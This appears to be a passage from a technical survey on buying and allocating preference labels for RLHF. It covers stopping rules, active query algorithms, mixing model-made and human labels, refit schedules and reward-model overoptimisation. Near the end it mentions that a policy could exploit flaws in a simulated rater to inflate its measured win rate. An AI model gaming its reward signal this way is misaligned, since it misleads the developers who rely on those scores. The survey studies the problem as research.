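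The results for SEA suggest that selection can still help when the pool is narrow. SEA also chooses among responses from the current policy, but with a separate ensemble it beat random pairs at all three sizes, in the same experiments where APL lost its advantage. Oh and colleagues' negative result therefore counts more strongly against APL than against active selection in general. But the evidence for SEA is narrower, because its main experiments covered one task and used a rater that always gave the same answer to the same question.

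How much the extra computing time matters depends on the price of a label. If a GPU costs three dollars an hour, the additional 172 seconds per cycle cost about 14 cents. That is a lot if a small reward model supplies the labels almost for free, but very little if a doctor or lawyer has to read every response. Active selection is therefore most useful with expert raters, but Melikidze, Liu, Oh and their colleagues all used models as raters.

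## Spending a limited number of labels

A selection rule ranks the available comparisons, but the developer still has to decide how many labels to buy, whom to buy them from and when to stop. Some researchers let the learner buy at most $m$ labels. Others set a price per label and subtract the total cost from the learner's reward.

### Caps and prices

Suppose a developer has two policies, one of which wins 60 per cent of comparisons, and doesn't know which. It collects $m$ labels and keeps the policy that wins the majority. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of keeping the wrong one is at most $e^{-2m(0.6-0.5)^2} = e^{-0.02m}$. If an error costs as much as $L$ labels over the period of use, the total expected cost, measured in label prices, is at most

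$$L\,e^{-0.02m} + m.$$

One more label adds 1 to the second term and subtracts about $0.02L\,e^{-0.02m}$ from the first. The bound is smallest where these are equal, at $m = 50\ln(0.02L)$. With $L = 1{,}000$, that gives about 150 labels. If the policy will be used ten times as much, $L$ is 10,000 and the best number is about 265. Each further tenfold increase adds about 115, so the best number grows with the logarithm of use. The bound overstates the chance of error. With exact probabilities, the best numbers are 75 and 167, but the growth is just as slow.

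Now suppose the developer can buy at most 100 labels. By the same bound, with $L = 1{,}000$, one more label would save $20e^{-2}$, or about 2.7 times the price of a label. Economists call this value the cap's *shadow price*. A developer with no cap who had to pay that much per label would also stop at 100. With a cap of 200, the shadow price is only 0.37 times the real price, so the developer should buy only about 150 labels.

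The shadow price also determines how to divide a limited number of labels among several decisions. Suppose 200 labels must cover two choices like the one above, and an error costs 1,000 times the price of a label in the first and 100 times in the second. An equal split limits the total expected loss to 149 label prices. Giving 158 labels to the first choice and 42 to the second limits it to 86, because the last label then saves about the same amount in each choice.

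This equivalence between caps and prices holds only if each label is worth less than the one before. In the earlier example with a known policy worth 0.70, it took at least two answers to change the decision, so no positive price would lead the developer to plan on buying exactly one label.

### Stopping when the answer is clear

A developer that sees each label as it arrives can do better by deciding when to stop than by fixing $m$ in advance. If one policy is ahead by $k$ wins, the odds that it is the better one are $1.5^k$ to 1, however many labels have been used. With $L = 1{,}000$, the best rule is to stop at a lead of 11, where the odds are about 86 to 1. This rule uses 54 labels on average and has an error rate of 1.1 per cent, compared with 3.9 per cent for the best fixed number of labels, 75. But the price per label controls only the average number used, and some runs take more than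 100, so a developer with a hard cap must sometimes stop before either policy reaches that lead.

The rule depends on knowing that the better policy wins 60 per cent of the time. If it wins only 52 per cent, stopping at a lead of 11 takes about 114 labels on average and picks the wrong policy 29 per cent of the time. Picking the wrong policy matters less in this case because the difference in reward is only a fifth as large, but the developer buys twice as many labels as it would at 60 per cent.

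*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) uses a stopping rule that doesn't need the gap. Its algorithm, UserAlign, picks one response for one user from a fixed pool of 20 or 40. It keeps the set of reward functions consistent with the user's answers so far. At each step it takes the response that currently looks best and finds the rival that could beat it by the largest amount under any function in the set. If that amount is at most $\varepsilon$, a tolerance the developer chooses, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it asks the user to compare the two. With high probability, the response it returns is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the pool.

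This guarantee requires ruling out reward functions very cautiously. With 64 features and the settings from the experiments, the published formula excludes no reward function until the user has answered about 450 questions. Each answer can add at most 3 units of log-loss against a function, and the total needed to exclude one is by then more than 1,350. The practical version therefore assumes every answer is correct and discards any function that predicts the opposite preference. It stops much sooner, but one careless answer can eliminate the function that matches the user's true preferences.

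Pădurean and colleagues also recruited 960 people. They fixed the number of questions in advance, so the study tested the choice of questions but not the stopping rule. When participants followed their own tastes in food, UserAlign's choice after ten questions beat the model's default answer 86 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for a method that asked about random pairs. With images and 20 questions, the figures were 82 and 79 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error.

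### At most m labels in T rounds

A system in public use has to spread its labels over a stream of prompts it can't see in advance. In *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026) study a learner that sends each of $T$ prompts to one of $K$ language models and may see at most $m$ rewards. They chose a hard cap because it is unclear beforehand how much reward a label is worth.

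Their algorithm requests one evaluation of a language model for every $T/m$ prompts that model answers, which keeps the total within the cap. It chooses which prompt to evaluate from all those the model has answered so far, not just the latest, and picks the one that most increases the determinant of the data matrix, as in D-optimal design. If models differ in how much they cost to evaluate, the interval between a model's evaluations grows in proportion to its cost.

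With $d$ features, regret is at most of order $dT\sqrt{K/m}$, ignoring logarithms. If each label costs $c$, the sum of this bound and the labelling cost is smallest when $m$ is proportional to $(T/c)^{2/3}$. Ten times the use then justifies 4.6 times as many labels, a much larger increase than the fixed 115 extra labels in the two-policy example. The gap in that example stays at 60 per cent against 40, whereas the worst-case bound also covers problems in which the best models are so close that more use makes ever smaller differences worth resolving.

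Wei and colleagues tested the method on 60,000 prompts and six models. The last column of the table is an estimate of the shadow price, calculated from their results.

| Labels allowed | Total regret | Regret saved per extra label |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,583 | |
| 2,000 | 3,084 | 0.50 |
| 5,000 | 2,296 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 1,839 | 0.09 |
| 20,000 | 1,568 | 0.03 |

A developer who values a label at 0.1 units of reward should thus stop between 5,000 and 10,000 labels. Being able to ask about earlier prompts helped at every budget. With 20,000 labels, a learner that could ask only about the current prompt had a regret of 2,091. The advantage of looking back disappeared when one observation revealed the rewards of all six models. With 1,000 such observations, the learner limited to the current prompt did slightly better, with a regret of 632 against 673.

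### AURORA: asking only when the best response is in doubt

A regular schedule keeps buying labels after the learner knows the answer. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning with Preference-Based Active Queries*, give a contextual dueling bandit algorithm, AURORA, that stops asking about such prompts. For each prompt, the learner does the following:

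1. It keeps every preference function that fits the past answers closely enough.
2. It lists the responses that are best under at least one of those functions.
3. If the list has one entry, it shows that response and buys no label.
4. If the list has several entries, it draws two of them, shows them to the rater and updates on the answer.

At first, the learner draws evenly from the list. Once its possible regret so far reaches about $\sqrt{AT}$, where $A$ is the number of possible responses, it switches to inverse gap weighting, which draws responses with smaller estimated gaps more often. For three responses with estimated gaps of 0, 0.1 and 0.5, and a typical weight of 20, the probabilities are about 0.72, 0.20 and 0.08.

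The number of labels depends on the *gap* $\Delta$, the smallest amount, across all prompts, by which the best response beats any other. Whenever the list has more than one entry, the remaining functions must disagree by at least $\Delta$ about some pair on it. Each answer reduces these disagreements, so they can't continue forever. Ignoring logarithms and a factor for how hard the preference function is to fit, the number of queries is at most of order $A^3d^2/\Delta^2$, where $d$ measures the complexity of the set of functions. Sekhari and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with the best worst-case regret can avoid the dependence on $1/\Delta^2$.

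AURORA doesn't require the value of $\Delta$. It still works when some prompts have almost tied responses, but the bound gains a term that grows with the square of the number of such prompts. Ignoring the other factors, a thousand such prompts out of a million are enough to make the bound no better than labelling every prompt. The factor $A^3$ is another obstacle for language models, since it is already 4,096 with 16 candidate responses.

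### APPO: a threshold on uncertainty

Ji, He and Gu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, remove the dependence on $A$ by assuming that the reward is linear in $d$ known features. Their algorithm is called active proximal policy optimisation (APPO). In each round:

1. The learner estimates the feature weights from the labels it has bought.
2. It draws a baseline response at random.
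3. It finds the response with the highest estimated advantage over the baseline, plus a bonus for uncertainty.
4. It computes the epistemic uncertainty $u$ of the difference between the two responses, much as in the earlier formality and accuracy example.
5. If $u$ is at most a threshold $\Gamma$, it uses the chosen response, buys no label and leaves the policy unchanged.
6. If $u$ is above $\Gamma$, it draws a new response from the policy, has a rater compare it with the baseline, and raises the policy's probability of responses with a high estimated advantage.

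The limit on queries follows from how $u$ shrinks. After $n$ labels along one feature direction, $u$ is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so it falls below $\Gamma$ after about $1/\Gamma^2$ labels. Covering $d$ directions takes about $d/\Gamma^2$. The error of an estimated reward difference can be about $\sqrt{d}$ times $u$, so the learner needs $u$ to be below $\Delta/\sqrt{d}$ before it can tell the best response from the rest. Setting $\Gamma = \Delta/\sqrt{d}$ gives

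$$\text{queries} \lesssim \frac{d^2}{\Delta^2}, \qquad \text{regret} \lesssim \frac{d^2}{\Delta},$$

up to constants and logarithms. Here $\Delta$ is the smallest non-zero difference in reward between the best response to a prompt and any other response, so exact ties don't count. With $d = 10$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, the expressions give 10,000 queries and a regret of 1,000. Halving $\Delta$ to 0.05 quadruples the queries to 40,000 and doubles the regret to 2,000. Neither limit grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

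Ji and colleagues defend the assumption of a gap by arguing that people can't perceive tiny differences in quality. They point to the UltraFeedback dataset, where the smallest non-zero difference is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. But any rating scale with coarse steps produces such a gap, whatever the underlying preferences are. On a scale from 0 to 1, the UltraFeedback gap is 0.05. With the 2,000 features of the earlier last-layer example, $d^2/\Delta^2$ is then 1.6 billion, so the bound is too large to be useful for a language model.

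The developer also has to know the gap $\Delta$ to set the threshold. If the developer assumes a gap of 0.1 when the true gap is 0.05, the learner requests about a quarter of the labels it needs. It can then settle on a response that is worse by 0.05 and never request another label for it, which could add 50,000 to its regret over a million rounds. If the threshold is too low, the learner requests labels that can't change its choice, and at $\Gamma = 0$ it requests one in every round. Ji and colleagues suggest searching over several values, but on new data each trial would need its own labels.

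The threshold also does not depend on what a label costs, so APPO would select the same questions at one cent each as at a hundred dollars. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) describes the same weakness in systems that send each prompt to a cheap or an expensive model. A fixed cutoff only approximates ranking by marginal value, and developers have to reset it whenever the price difference changes.

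### ADPO: the model's own labels

For language models, Ji and colleagues turn APPO into active direct preference optimisation (ADPO). They replace $u$ with the difference in DPO's implicit reward between the two responses. If that difference is at most a threshold $\gamma$, the learner requests a human label. If it is larger, the learner trains on its own prediction as the label.

As a result, ADPO's threshold selects comparisons that the model predicts to be close, as the entropy rule does, whereas APPO's selects unfamiliar ones. A pair that the model confidently misjudges will therefore get no label from a rater. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs for APPO do not cover ADPO.

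The experiments used about 62,000 comparisons that already had labels to train Zephyr-Beta, a 7-billion-parameter model, and recorded how many labels each method used. Scores are averages over three multiple-choice benchmarks, on which the starting model averaged 59.8.

| Training method | Labels used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all labels | 62,000 | 62.8 |
| ADPO, ignoring confident pairs | 34,000 | 62.9 |
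| ADPO, using its own labels for them | 16,000 | 65.9 |

On a second model, ADPO used 3,652 labels instead of 6,751 and again had the higher average. Most of its advantage on Zephyr-Beta came from one benchmark, TruthfulQA. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 judged the written answers, Zephyr-Beta scored slightly lower with ADPO than with DPO (7.20 against 7.41).

The middle row shows that skipping confident pairs saves almost half the labels without lowering the score. The higher score in the last row comes from the model's own labels, which is odd because only 76 per cent of those 43,904 labels agreed with the dataset. Thresholds from 1.0 to 1.5 gave almost the same average, but the score fell back towards DPO's when a higher threshold made the learner request nearly all the labels. Since more labels from raters lowered the score, the benchmark probably measures something other than agreement with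 the raters. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a developer can skip labels than that the model's predictions can replace them.

At $\gamma = 1.3$, the setting in the table, the model labels a pair itself when it gives one response at least a 79 per cent chance of winning. The observed 76 per cent means it was somewhat overconfident. Training on its own label makes the model favour the predicted winner more. If the prediction is wrong, the implicit difference still moves further above the threshold, so a rater is even less likely to see that pair.

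### Dividing labels between people and models

*COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) spends part of the label budget on checking confident predictions. It trains models on mathematics and physics problems in four rounds, with 300 bought labels in each. The model answers every problem eight times, and CoAct pairs a response that has the most common final answer (the winner) with one that has the rarest (the loser). If the most common answer's share is below a threshold, the pair is a candidate for a bought label, with priority for the lowest shares. Above the threshold, CoAct normally keeps the model's label, but it also buys labels for the confident pairs whose problems are furthest, in the model's internal representation, from any problem where a bought label has confirmed the model's label.

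In the last round on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, 83 per cent of the confident pairs that CoAct selected to check this way were wrong. The share was 70 per cent when the least consistent of the confident pairs were chosen, and far lower when pairs were chosen at random.

On GSM8K, CoAct raised the accuracy of Llama3-8B from 23.5 to 43.6 per cent, compared with 39.4 for the best rival selection rule. Without the model-made labels and the extra problems the model wrote for itself, accuracy reached only 36.4. The method did worse when the model started out weak. On the harder MATH benchmark, where Llama3-8B began at 4.6 per cent, CoAct reached 8.5 after one round, compared with 11.4 for random selection, but it was ahead by the third. The best confidence threshold was four or five matching answers out of eight. A lower threshold let in too many wrong labels, and a higher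 one left too few labels to train on.

Models produced all the labels. GPT-5 played the human expert, with the correct answers as a reference, so the results concern dividing labels between a strong model and a weak one. The method also needs problems with a definite final answer, because it relies on finding the most common answer among eight responses, which isn't possible for a task like writing a letter.

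Xu and colleagues prove a formula for the value of mixed labels. If $N_o$ labels are correct and $N_{ai}$ model-made labels are wrong at a rate of $\varepsilon$, adding the latter divides the final policy gap by at least

$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{N_{ai}(1-2\varepsilon)^2}{N_o}}.$$

A model-made label with error rate $\varepsilon$ is worth $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ of a correct one, which is 0.64 at an error rate of 10 per cent and 0.27 at 24 per cent.

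The same factor gives a quick rule for choosing between human raters without the planning used in active teacher selection, described earlier. A label from an expert who charges a dollar and errs 5 per cent of the time counts as 0.81 of a correct label. A label from a crowd worker who charges ten cents and errs 30 per cent of the time counts as 0.16, or 1.6 per dollar. The developer should hire the expert if the feedback budget limits the number of queries, and the crowd worker if it limits spending.

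When applied to models, the rule gives results that look too good to be true. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of a human label at 50 cents to a dollar and that of a synthetic label at about a tenth of a cent. At that synthetic price, the rule implies that a model that errs 45 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, would provide the equivalent of a correct label for ten cents.

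The weak point is the assumption that errors are equally likely on every pair. Suppose a model labels 90 per cent of ordinary pairs correctly, but only 30 per cent of pairs that set a long, vague answer against a short, correct one. If these difficult pairs make up a tenth of the data, the model's overall error rate is 16 per cent, and the formula gives each label a value of 0.46. But if the difficult pairs already have 1,000 correct human labels, adding more than 2,500 model labels turns the majority against the short answers, and adding still more makes the wrong result look more certain.

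Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. If three raters each err 20 per cent of the time independently, their majority vote is wrong about 10 per cent of the time, but if they all err on the same pairs, it is still wrong 20 per cent of the time. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a labelling system that uses many language models, gives them nearly the same guideline as its human annotators, and shows them up to eight examples from a trusted set. The guideline and examples can correct misunderstandings of the task, but they may not remove a preference that all the models share. To detect such a preference, the developer needs human labels on a random sample of the pairs that the models label with confidence, broken down by type of pair.

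A small test with human judges suggests that model-made labels are useful but not equivalent to the original labels. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used a probe, which reads a language model's internal activations, to label the training data. When four annotators compared answers, DPO models trained on these labels clearly beat ones trained on random labels but did worse than ones trained on the 50,000 original labels. With IPO, an alternative to DPO, the probe's labels did better than the originals.

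### Demonstrations or comparisons

A developer can also pay people to write demonstrations, which are good answers for the model to imitate. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) divided budgets of up to 20,000 examples between demonstrations and comparisons, in more than 1,000 training runs on four tasks. Below about 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With larger budgets, the best share of comparisons rose, often to three quarters. On three of the tasks, training on 5,000 examples that were one quarter demonstrations worked as well as training on 20,000 that were three quarters demonstrations.

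Training on comparisons alone worked poorly, especially in mathematics. The untrained model often gave an answer without working, so step-by-step solutions had a very low probability under the reference policy, and DPO penalises large moves away from that policy. Training first on demonstrations, using less than 10 per cent of the budget, fixed this and improved results on mathematical benchmarks by 15 to 20 per cent.

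These budgets count examples, but demonstrations and comparisons can differ in price. When Raghavendra and colleagues generated mathematics data with GPT-4o, a demonstration cost 0.23 cents and a comparison 0.11 cents. The case for comparisons is therefore stronger when the budget is measured in money rather than examples. The ratio may differ for human work, where writing a solution can take far longer than choosing between two.

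Finding the exact best split may not be worthwhile, since every trial means training the model again. Wang and colleagues tested five splits, from no demonstrations to all demonstrations, on models with up to 14 billion parameters. On most tasks, the splits that came within 10 per cent of the best result covered 55 to 75 per cent of the possible range. Splits that worked for a small model usually worked for a larger one too, so a developer can run the trials on the small one.

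A tolerance of 10 per cent is generous, however, as it would let a model's accuracy fall from 60 to 54 per cent. The acceptable range also tended to widen with model size, but Wang and colleagues caution that this can be a side effect of the measure, because larger models have higher best scores and 10 per cent of a higher score is a larger drop. Their analysis also leaves out budgets below 5,000 examples, where results were erratic, so it offers little guidance to a developer who can collect only a few hundred labels.

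## Deciding when to update the reward model

Labels are useful only once a model has learned from them, so a developer who buys labels must also decide how often to refit the reward model. Between refits the policy keeps changing, so the responses the reward model scores look less and less like the ones it learned from. Frequent refitting avoids this, but it takes more computation and can destabilise training.

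A simple calculation shows what the best interval depends on. Suppose a refit costs as much as $C$ labels. Suppose also that a label loses a fraction $s$ of its value for every label bought since the last refit, because it compares responses from an increasingly outdated policy. With a refit every $n$ labels, the average loss per label is

$$\frac{C}{n} + \frac{s\,n}{2},$$

which is smallest at $n = \sqrt{2C/s}$. If a refit costs 500 labels and $s$ is one in 100,000, the developer should refit every 10,000 labels. A refit that costs four times as much doubles the interval. An interval of 64 labels is best only if an update costs about a fiftieth of a label, so frequent updating requires a much cheaper kind of update.

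### Overoptimisation

Suppose raters value a response of $\ell$ hundred words at $4\ell - \ell^2$, which makes 200 words the ideal length. The starting policy writes about 100 words. A simple reward model fitted to comparisons of such responses learns that each extra hundred words adds about 2 points. As a policy trained on this score writes longer responses, its true reward rises from 3 to 4 at 200 words, then falls to 3 at 300 and 0 at 400. The reward model's score keeps rising throughout, a failure called *overoptimisation*. If the developer had collected new labels when responses reached 200 words, the refitted model would have shown no benefit from further length.

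More labels on the original responses would not have helped. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues more generally that when a reward model cannot represent the raters' preferences exactly, training may fail to find the best policy even with unlimited labels.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by letting a large "gold" reward model play the part of the raters. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They measured the policy's distance from its starting point as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

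$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and its data. The score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and then declines. Reward models of every size learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, so an earlier fit is of little use.

The same formula gives a prediction for refitting. If training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each with a newly fitted reward model, the total score is

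$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

Refitting therefore adds $\beta d \log k$. The derivation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same in every round and that the distances add across rounds. Taken literally, the formula implies that each round can repeat the first round's full gain, so ten rounds would raise the highest attainable score tenfold. Gao and colleagues say that the formula can hold only up to some number of rounds and leave testing it to later work.

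In this formula, refitting also doesn't reduce the loss caused by noise in the reward model's scores. A policy optimized for high scores is partly selected for that noise. If noise makes up a fifth of the variance in scores, and both the noise and the rest of the score are normally distributed, then on average a fifth of any rise in the score is noise, even for familiar kinds of response.

### How far one set of labels can take a policy

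Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy should move for a given number of labels. In their model, the rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses suits any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$ from the starting policy, the expected gain is at most

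$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

A policy with divergence $K$ can do roughly as well as picking the best of $e^K$ responses, and the best of $N$ normal draws lies about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the average. But $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and the labels give no information about the rest. Moving the policy further than $K \approx \log(pM)$ therefore brings no gain and risks overoptimisation.

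They tested the formula with labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these labels, then used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses. The highest gold score grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of labels, although plain $\log M$ fitted about as well for the smallest reward model. Under the square-root law, going from 600 to 300,000 labels raises the gain by only about 40 per cent.

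All these labels compared responses from the fixed starting policy, and the theory assumes that the developer chooses the pairs without knowing anything about the rewards. Updating the policy between batches breaks that assumption, but it may also avoid the slow growth in gain. By the same law, 75,000 labels give 94 per cent of the gain from 300,000. Suppose a developer bought 75,000 labels in each of four rounds, started each round from the previous round's policy, and found as much variation in quality each time as in the first round. The total gain would be nearly four times that of a single round of 300,000 labels. The variation probably shrinks as the policy improves, so the real benefit has to be measured by experiment.

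### Four rounds of retraining

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on small models. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs of answers. The researchers then fitted a new reward model with 70 or 160 million parameters and trained a 410-million-parameter policy against it.

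Each round brought the reward model's scores closer to the gold scores. But some overoptimisation remained after four rounds, and for most methods the gains shrank after the third, so the 2022 formula does not hold literally. The benefit was largest far from the starting policy. Beyond a KL divergence of about 200, first-round policies fell to negative gold scores, while fourth-round policies that had restarted from the original model stayed positive.

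That distance is far greater than the $\log M \approx 7$ that the square-root law suggests for 1,000 labels. The two figures are not comparable, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than picking the best of several responses. Many changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the reward. The law therefore describes how the safe distance grows with the number of labels, but it doesn't tell us what that distance should be for reinforcement learning.

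Fitting each new reward model to all the labels so far worked best, though quantity alone could explain the advantage, since by the fourth round this meant 4,000 labels instead of 1,000. Reward models fitted only to the latest 1,000 labels also did much better than the first round's reward model, so labels on the newer policy's responses were more useful than the same number of labels on the original model's responses.

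Wolf and colleagues also compared ways of starting the policy in each round. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. By then their responses had lost variety, so further training had little to select from. Interpolating between a round's initial and final weights gave steady improvement, but the worst runs did not recover. A developer who refits the reward model too late may therefore have an accurate reward model but a policy that can no longer benefit from it, unless an earlier copy of the policy is still available.

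### Offline, periodic and online training compared

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, Google DeepMind, March 2026) compared update schedules on a much larger model. The study trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on 200,000 prompts, with one label per prompt, in 3,125 batches of 64.

| Method | Source of the compared responses | Updates over 200,000 labels |
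|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | One reward model, then one policy |
| Periodic | The policy from the latest refit | A refit every 400 batches, so about eight |
| Online | The current policy | A small update after each of 3,125 batches |
| Online with selection | The current policy, in pairs chosen for uncertainty | The same |

In periodic training, each refit starts again from the original reward model and policy and uses all the labels so far. If each fit goes through its data once, eight refits process 14,325 batches, 4.6 times as many as a single fit. A full refit after every batch would process about 4.9 million, or nearly 1,600 times as many. This cost is why *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) adopts large batches with few policy updates. Asghari and colleagues reduce the cost by adjusting the existing models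 instead of replacing them. Each online step works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each prompt, the rater compares two of the 16, which the method picks at random.
3. The reward model takes one small training step on the 64 answers.
4. The policy takes a step on the labelled pairs, and on the pairs that the updated reward model scores highest and lowest.
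5. The policy takes another step on 64 fresh prompts, with the reward model supplying the scores and no rater involved.

The policy generates 32 responses per label this way, compared with four in offline training. A run with 20,000 labels still generates fewer responses in total (about 640,000) than an offline run with 200,000 labels (about 800,000).

Online methods without a reward model, which update the policy directly from the answers, did somewhat better than offline training but were not competitive with the method above.

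### Keeping frequent updates stable

Frequent updates can make training fail. *Visualising Policy-Reward Interplay to Inform Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training was unstable when each round used 5 per cent of the dataset but worked with 20 per cent. In the DeepMind study, where a batch is only 0.03 per cent of the data, earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed, which Asghari and colleagues call "tanking". Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but gave worse policies.

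Two features of their update rule address stability. For a response $y$ compared with $y'$, the policy changes in the direction

$$\Big(p(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon\Big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x),$$

where $p$ is the reward model's predicted probability that $y$ wins. Without $\varepsilon$, the rule makes likely winners more probable and likely losers less probable. The method also subtracts a KL penalty, which pulls the policy towards an *anchor*.

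The anchor is a running average of the policy's past weights. After each update, its weights $\bar\theta$ become $\eta\bar\theta + (1-\eta)\theta$, where $\theta$ are the policy's current weights. If $\eta$ were 0.99, the anchor would move 1 per cent of the way towards the policy each time and trail it by roughly a hundred updates. Unlike a penalty for leaving a fixed reference policy, a moving anchor limits how fast the policy can change but not how far it can go in total. The method therefore depends on the reward model staying accurate as the policy moves. All four schedules used the anchor, so it does not explain the differences between them.

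The second feature, the small positive constant $\varepsilon$ that Asghari and colleagues call an "affirmative nudge", prevented the collapse. Suppose the reward model gives $y$ a 60 per cent chance of winning. Training uses each pair in both orders, so without the constant the two responses get signals of $+0.10$ and $-0.10$. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, they get $+0.12$ and $-0.08$. If the two responses are tied, the constant makes both slightly more likely.

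Adding a constant to every signal may work by keeping probability from shifting to unlikely tokens. The policy samples each token only from the five it considers most likely, and the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over those five equals the gradient of the logarithm of their total probability. Leaving aside how the method picks pairs, the nudge therefore steadily raises that total. If the policy sampled from its full distribution, $\nabla\log\pi$ would average to zero and the constant would have no average effect. This explanation is an inference from the update rule, not a finding of the study.

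### What selection added

Like some of the selection methods described earlier, the fourth method measures the reward model's uncertainty with an ensemble of heads. It has 100 heads, each combining a small network with fixed random weights and another trained on the labels. The model's shared body learns only through a separate head that gives the best single estimate. These additions increase the parameter count by well under 5 per cent.

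Sixteen responses form 120 pairs, and the method shows the rater the pair whose predicted win probability varies most across the heads. The study's term for this is information-directed exploration, but the rule does not account for regret or use the information ratio described earlier. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

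This method used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate of offline training on 200,000. That is more than a tenfold gain in label efficiency, compared with the two- to fivefold gains that Asghari and colleagues attribute to earlier work.

The tenfold figure reflects the combined effect of online updating and selection. The study plots a separate curve for each method and concludes that online learning and selection each bring enormous gains, but it doesn't report how many labels online updating saves on its own. Comparing the two online methods isolates the effect of selection fairly well, since both use the same updates. The method that uses selection also has larger reward heads, but larger heads did not improve the other methods.

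Online and offline training differ in more than timing. The online method also adds the nudge, trains on the best and worst of 16 responses instead of random pairs, and takes extra policy steps on unlabelled prompts, so some of its advantage could come from these changes. To measure the effect of timing alone, a researcher would have to give periodic training the same pairs and policy updates, and change only the interval between refits.

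### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels with their method would match a billion with offline training. They fitted each method's win rate after $n$ labels with the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\frac{n}{a}\Big)^{-b}$$

and extended the curves. A billion labels is 5,000 times the size of their training set. To turn a tenfold gain at 20,000 labels into a thousandfold gain at a million, the exponent $b$ must be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline training. If the ratio were 1.8, the projected gain would be about 230-fold.

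The curve also makes both methods approach a win rate of 100 per cent. If offline training levels off below that, it may never match the new method, however many labels it uses, and the ratio would then have no finite value. Under the $\sqrt{\log M}$ law, offline training would improve more slowly than under a power law at very large $M$. The projection could therefore be too low as well as too high, and only the tenfold gain was measured.

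That measurement is limited by its use of simulated raters. The simulator was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It sampled its answers with exactly the probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model, so its underlying preferences had no cycles and never changed. The same simulator judged the final policies. If a policy had learned to exploit a flaw in the simulator, its measured win rate would have risen, whereas people might have noticed the problem.

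Other researchers also cannot easily check the result. The prompts came from an internal collection, and Asghari and colleagues write that they do not intend to give enough detail for others to reproduce the work. For instance, they omit the values of $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$.

### Labels on behaviour that the policy has abandoned

Updating often helps partly because raters then judge what the policy does now. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when raters judge earlier behaviour instead. In the methods they examined, simulated robots learn from a store of all their past behaviour. A selection rule picks clips from that store for raters to compare, commonly those on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most.

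In a simple navigation task, this rule mostly chose clips of movements that the current policy no longer made. Labels for these clips could improve the reward model overall but had little effect on the policy's next steps. Hu and colleagues call this *query-policy misalignment*. In the decision problem, such labels reduce uncertainty but have a low value of information.

Their remedy is to draw queries at random from the ten or so most recent trajectories. They also take half of the policy's training data from recent behaviour, so that the policy learns most where the reward model has fresh labels. On all six simulated walking and running tasks, this method, with a single reward model and no measure of uncertainty, clearly beat two rivals that used ensemble disagreement. It also did well on three robot-arm tasks. Performance fell when they drew 20 or 50 per cent of the queries from all stored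 trajectories instead. A program that knew the true reward answered the queries, so the labels contained no mistakes.

The method also created more labels by cutting each clip into shorter ones, which helped on some tasks. When the researchers added the changes one at a time, fresh queries alone helped, but the full improvement also required changing the policy's training data.

The DeepMind study's online methods avoid the problem because every query comes from the current policy. Offline training is the extreme case of the problem, since every label concerns the starting model's responses, which the trained policy may rarely produce. Rules that select queries from a fixed pool of responses carry the same risk.

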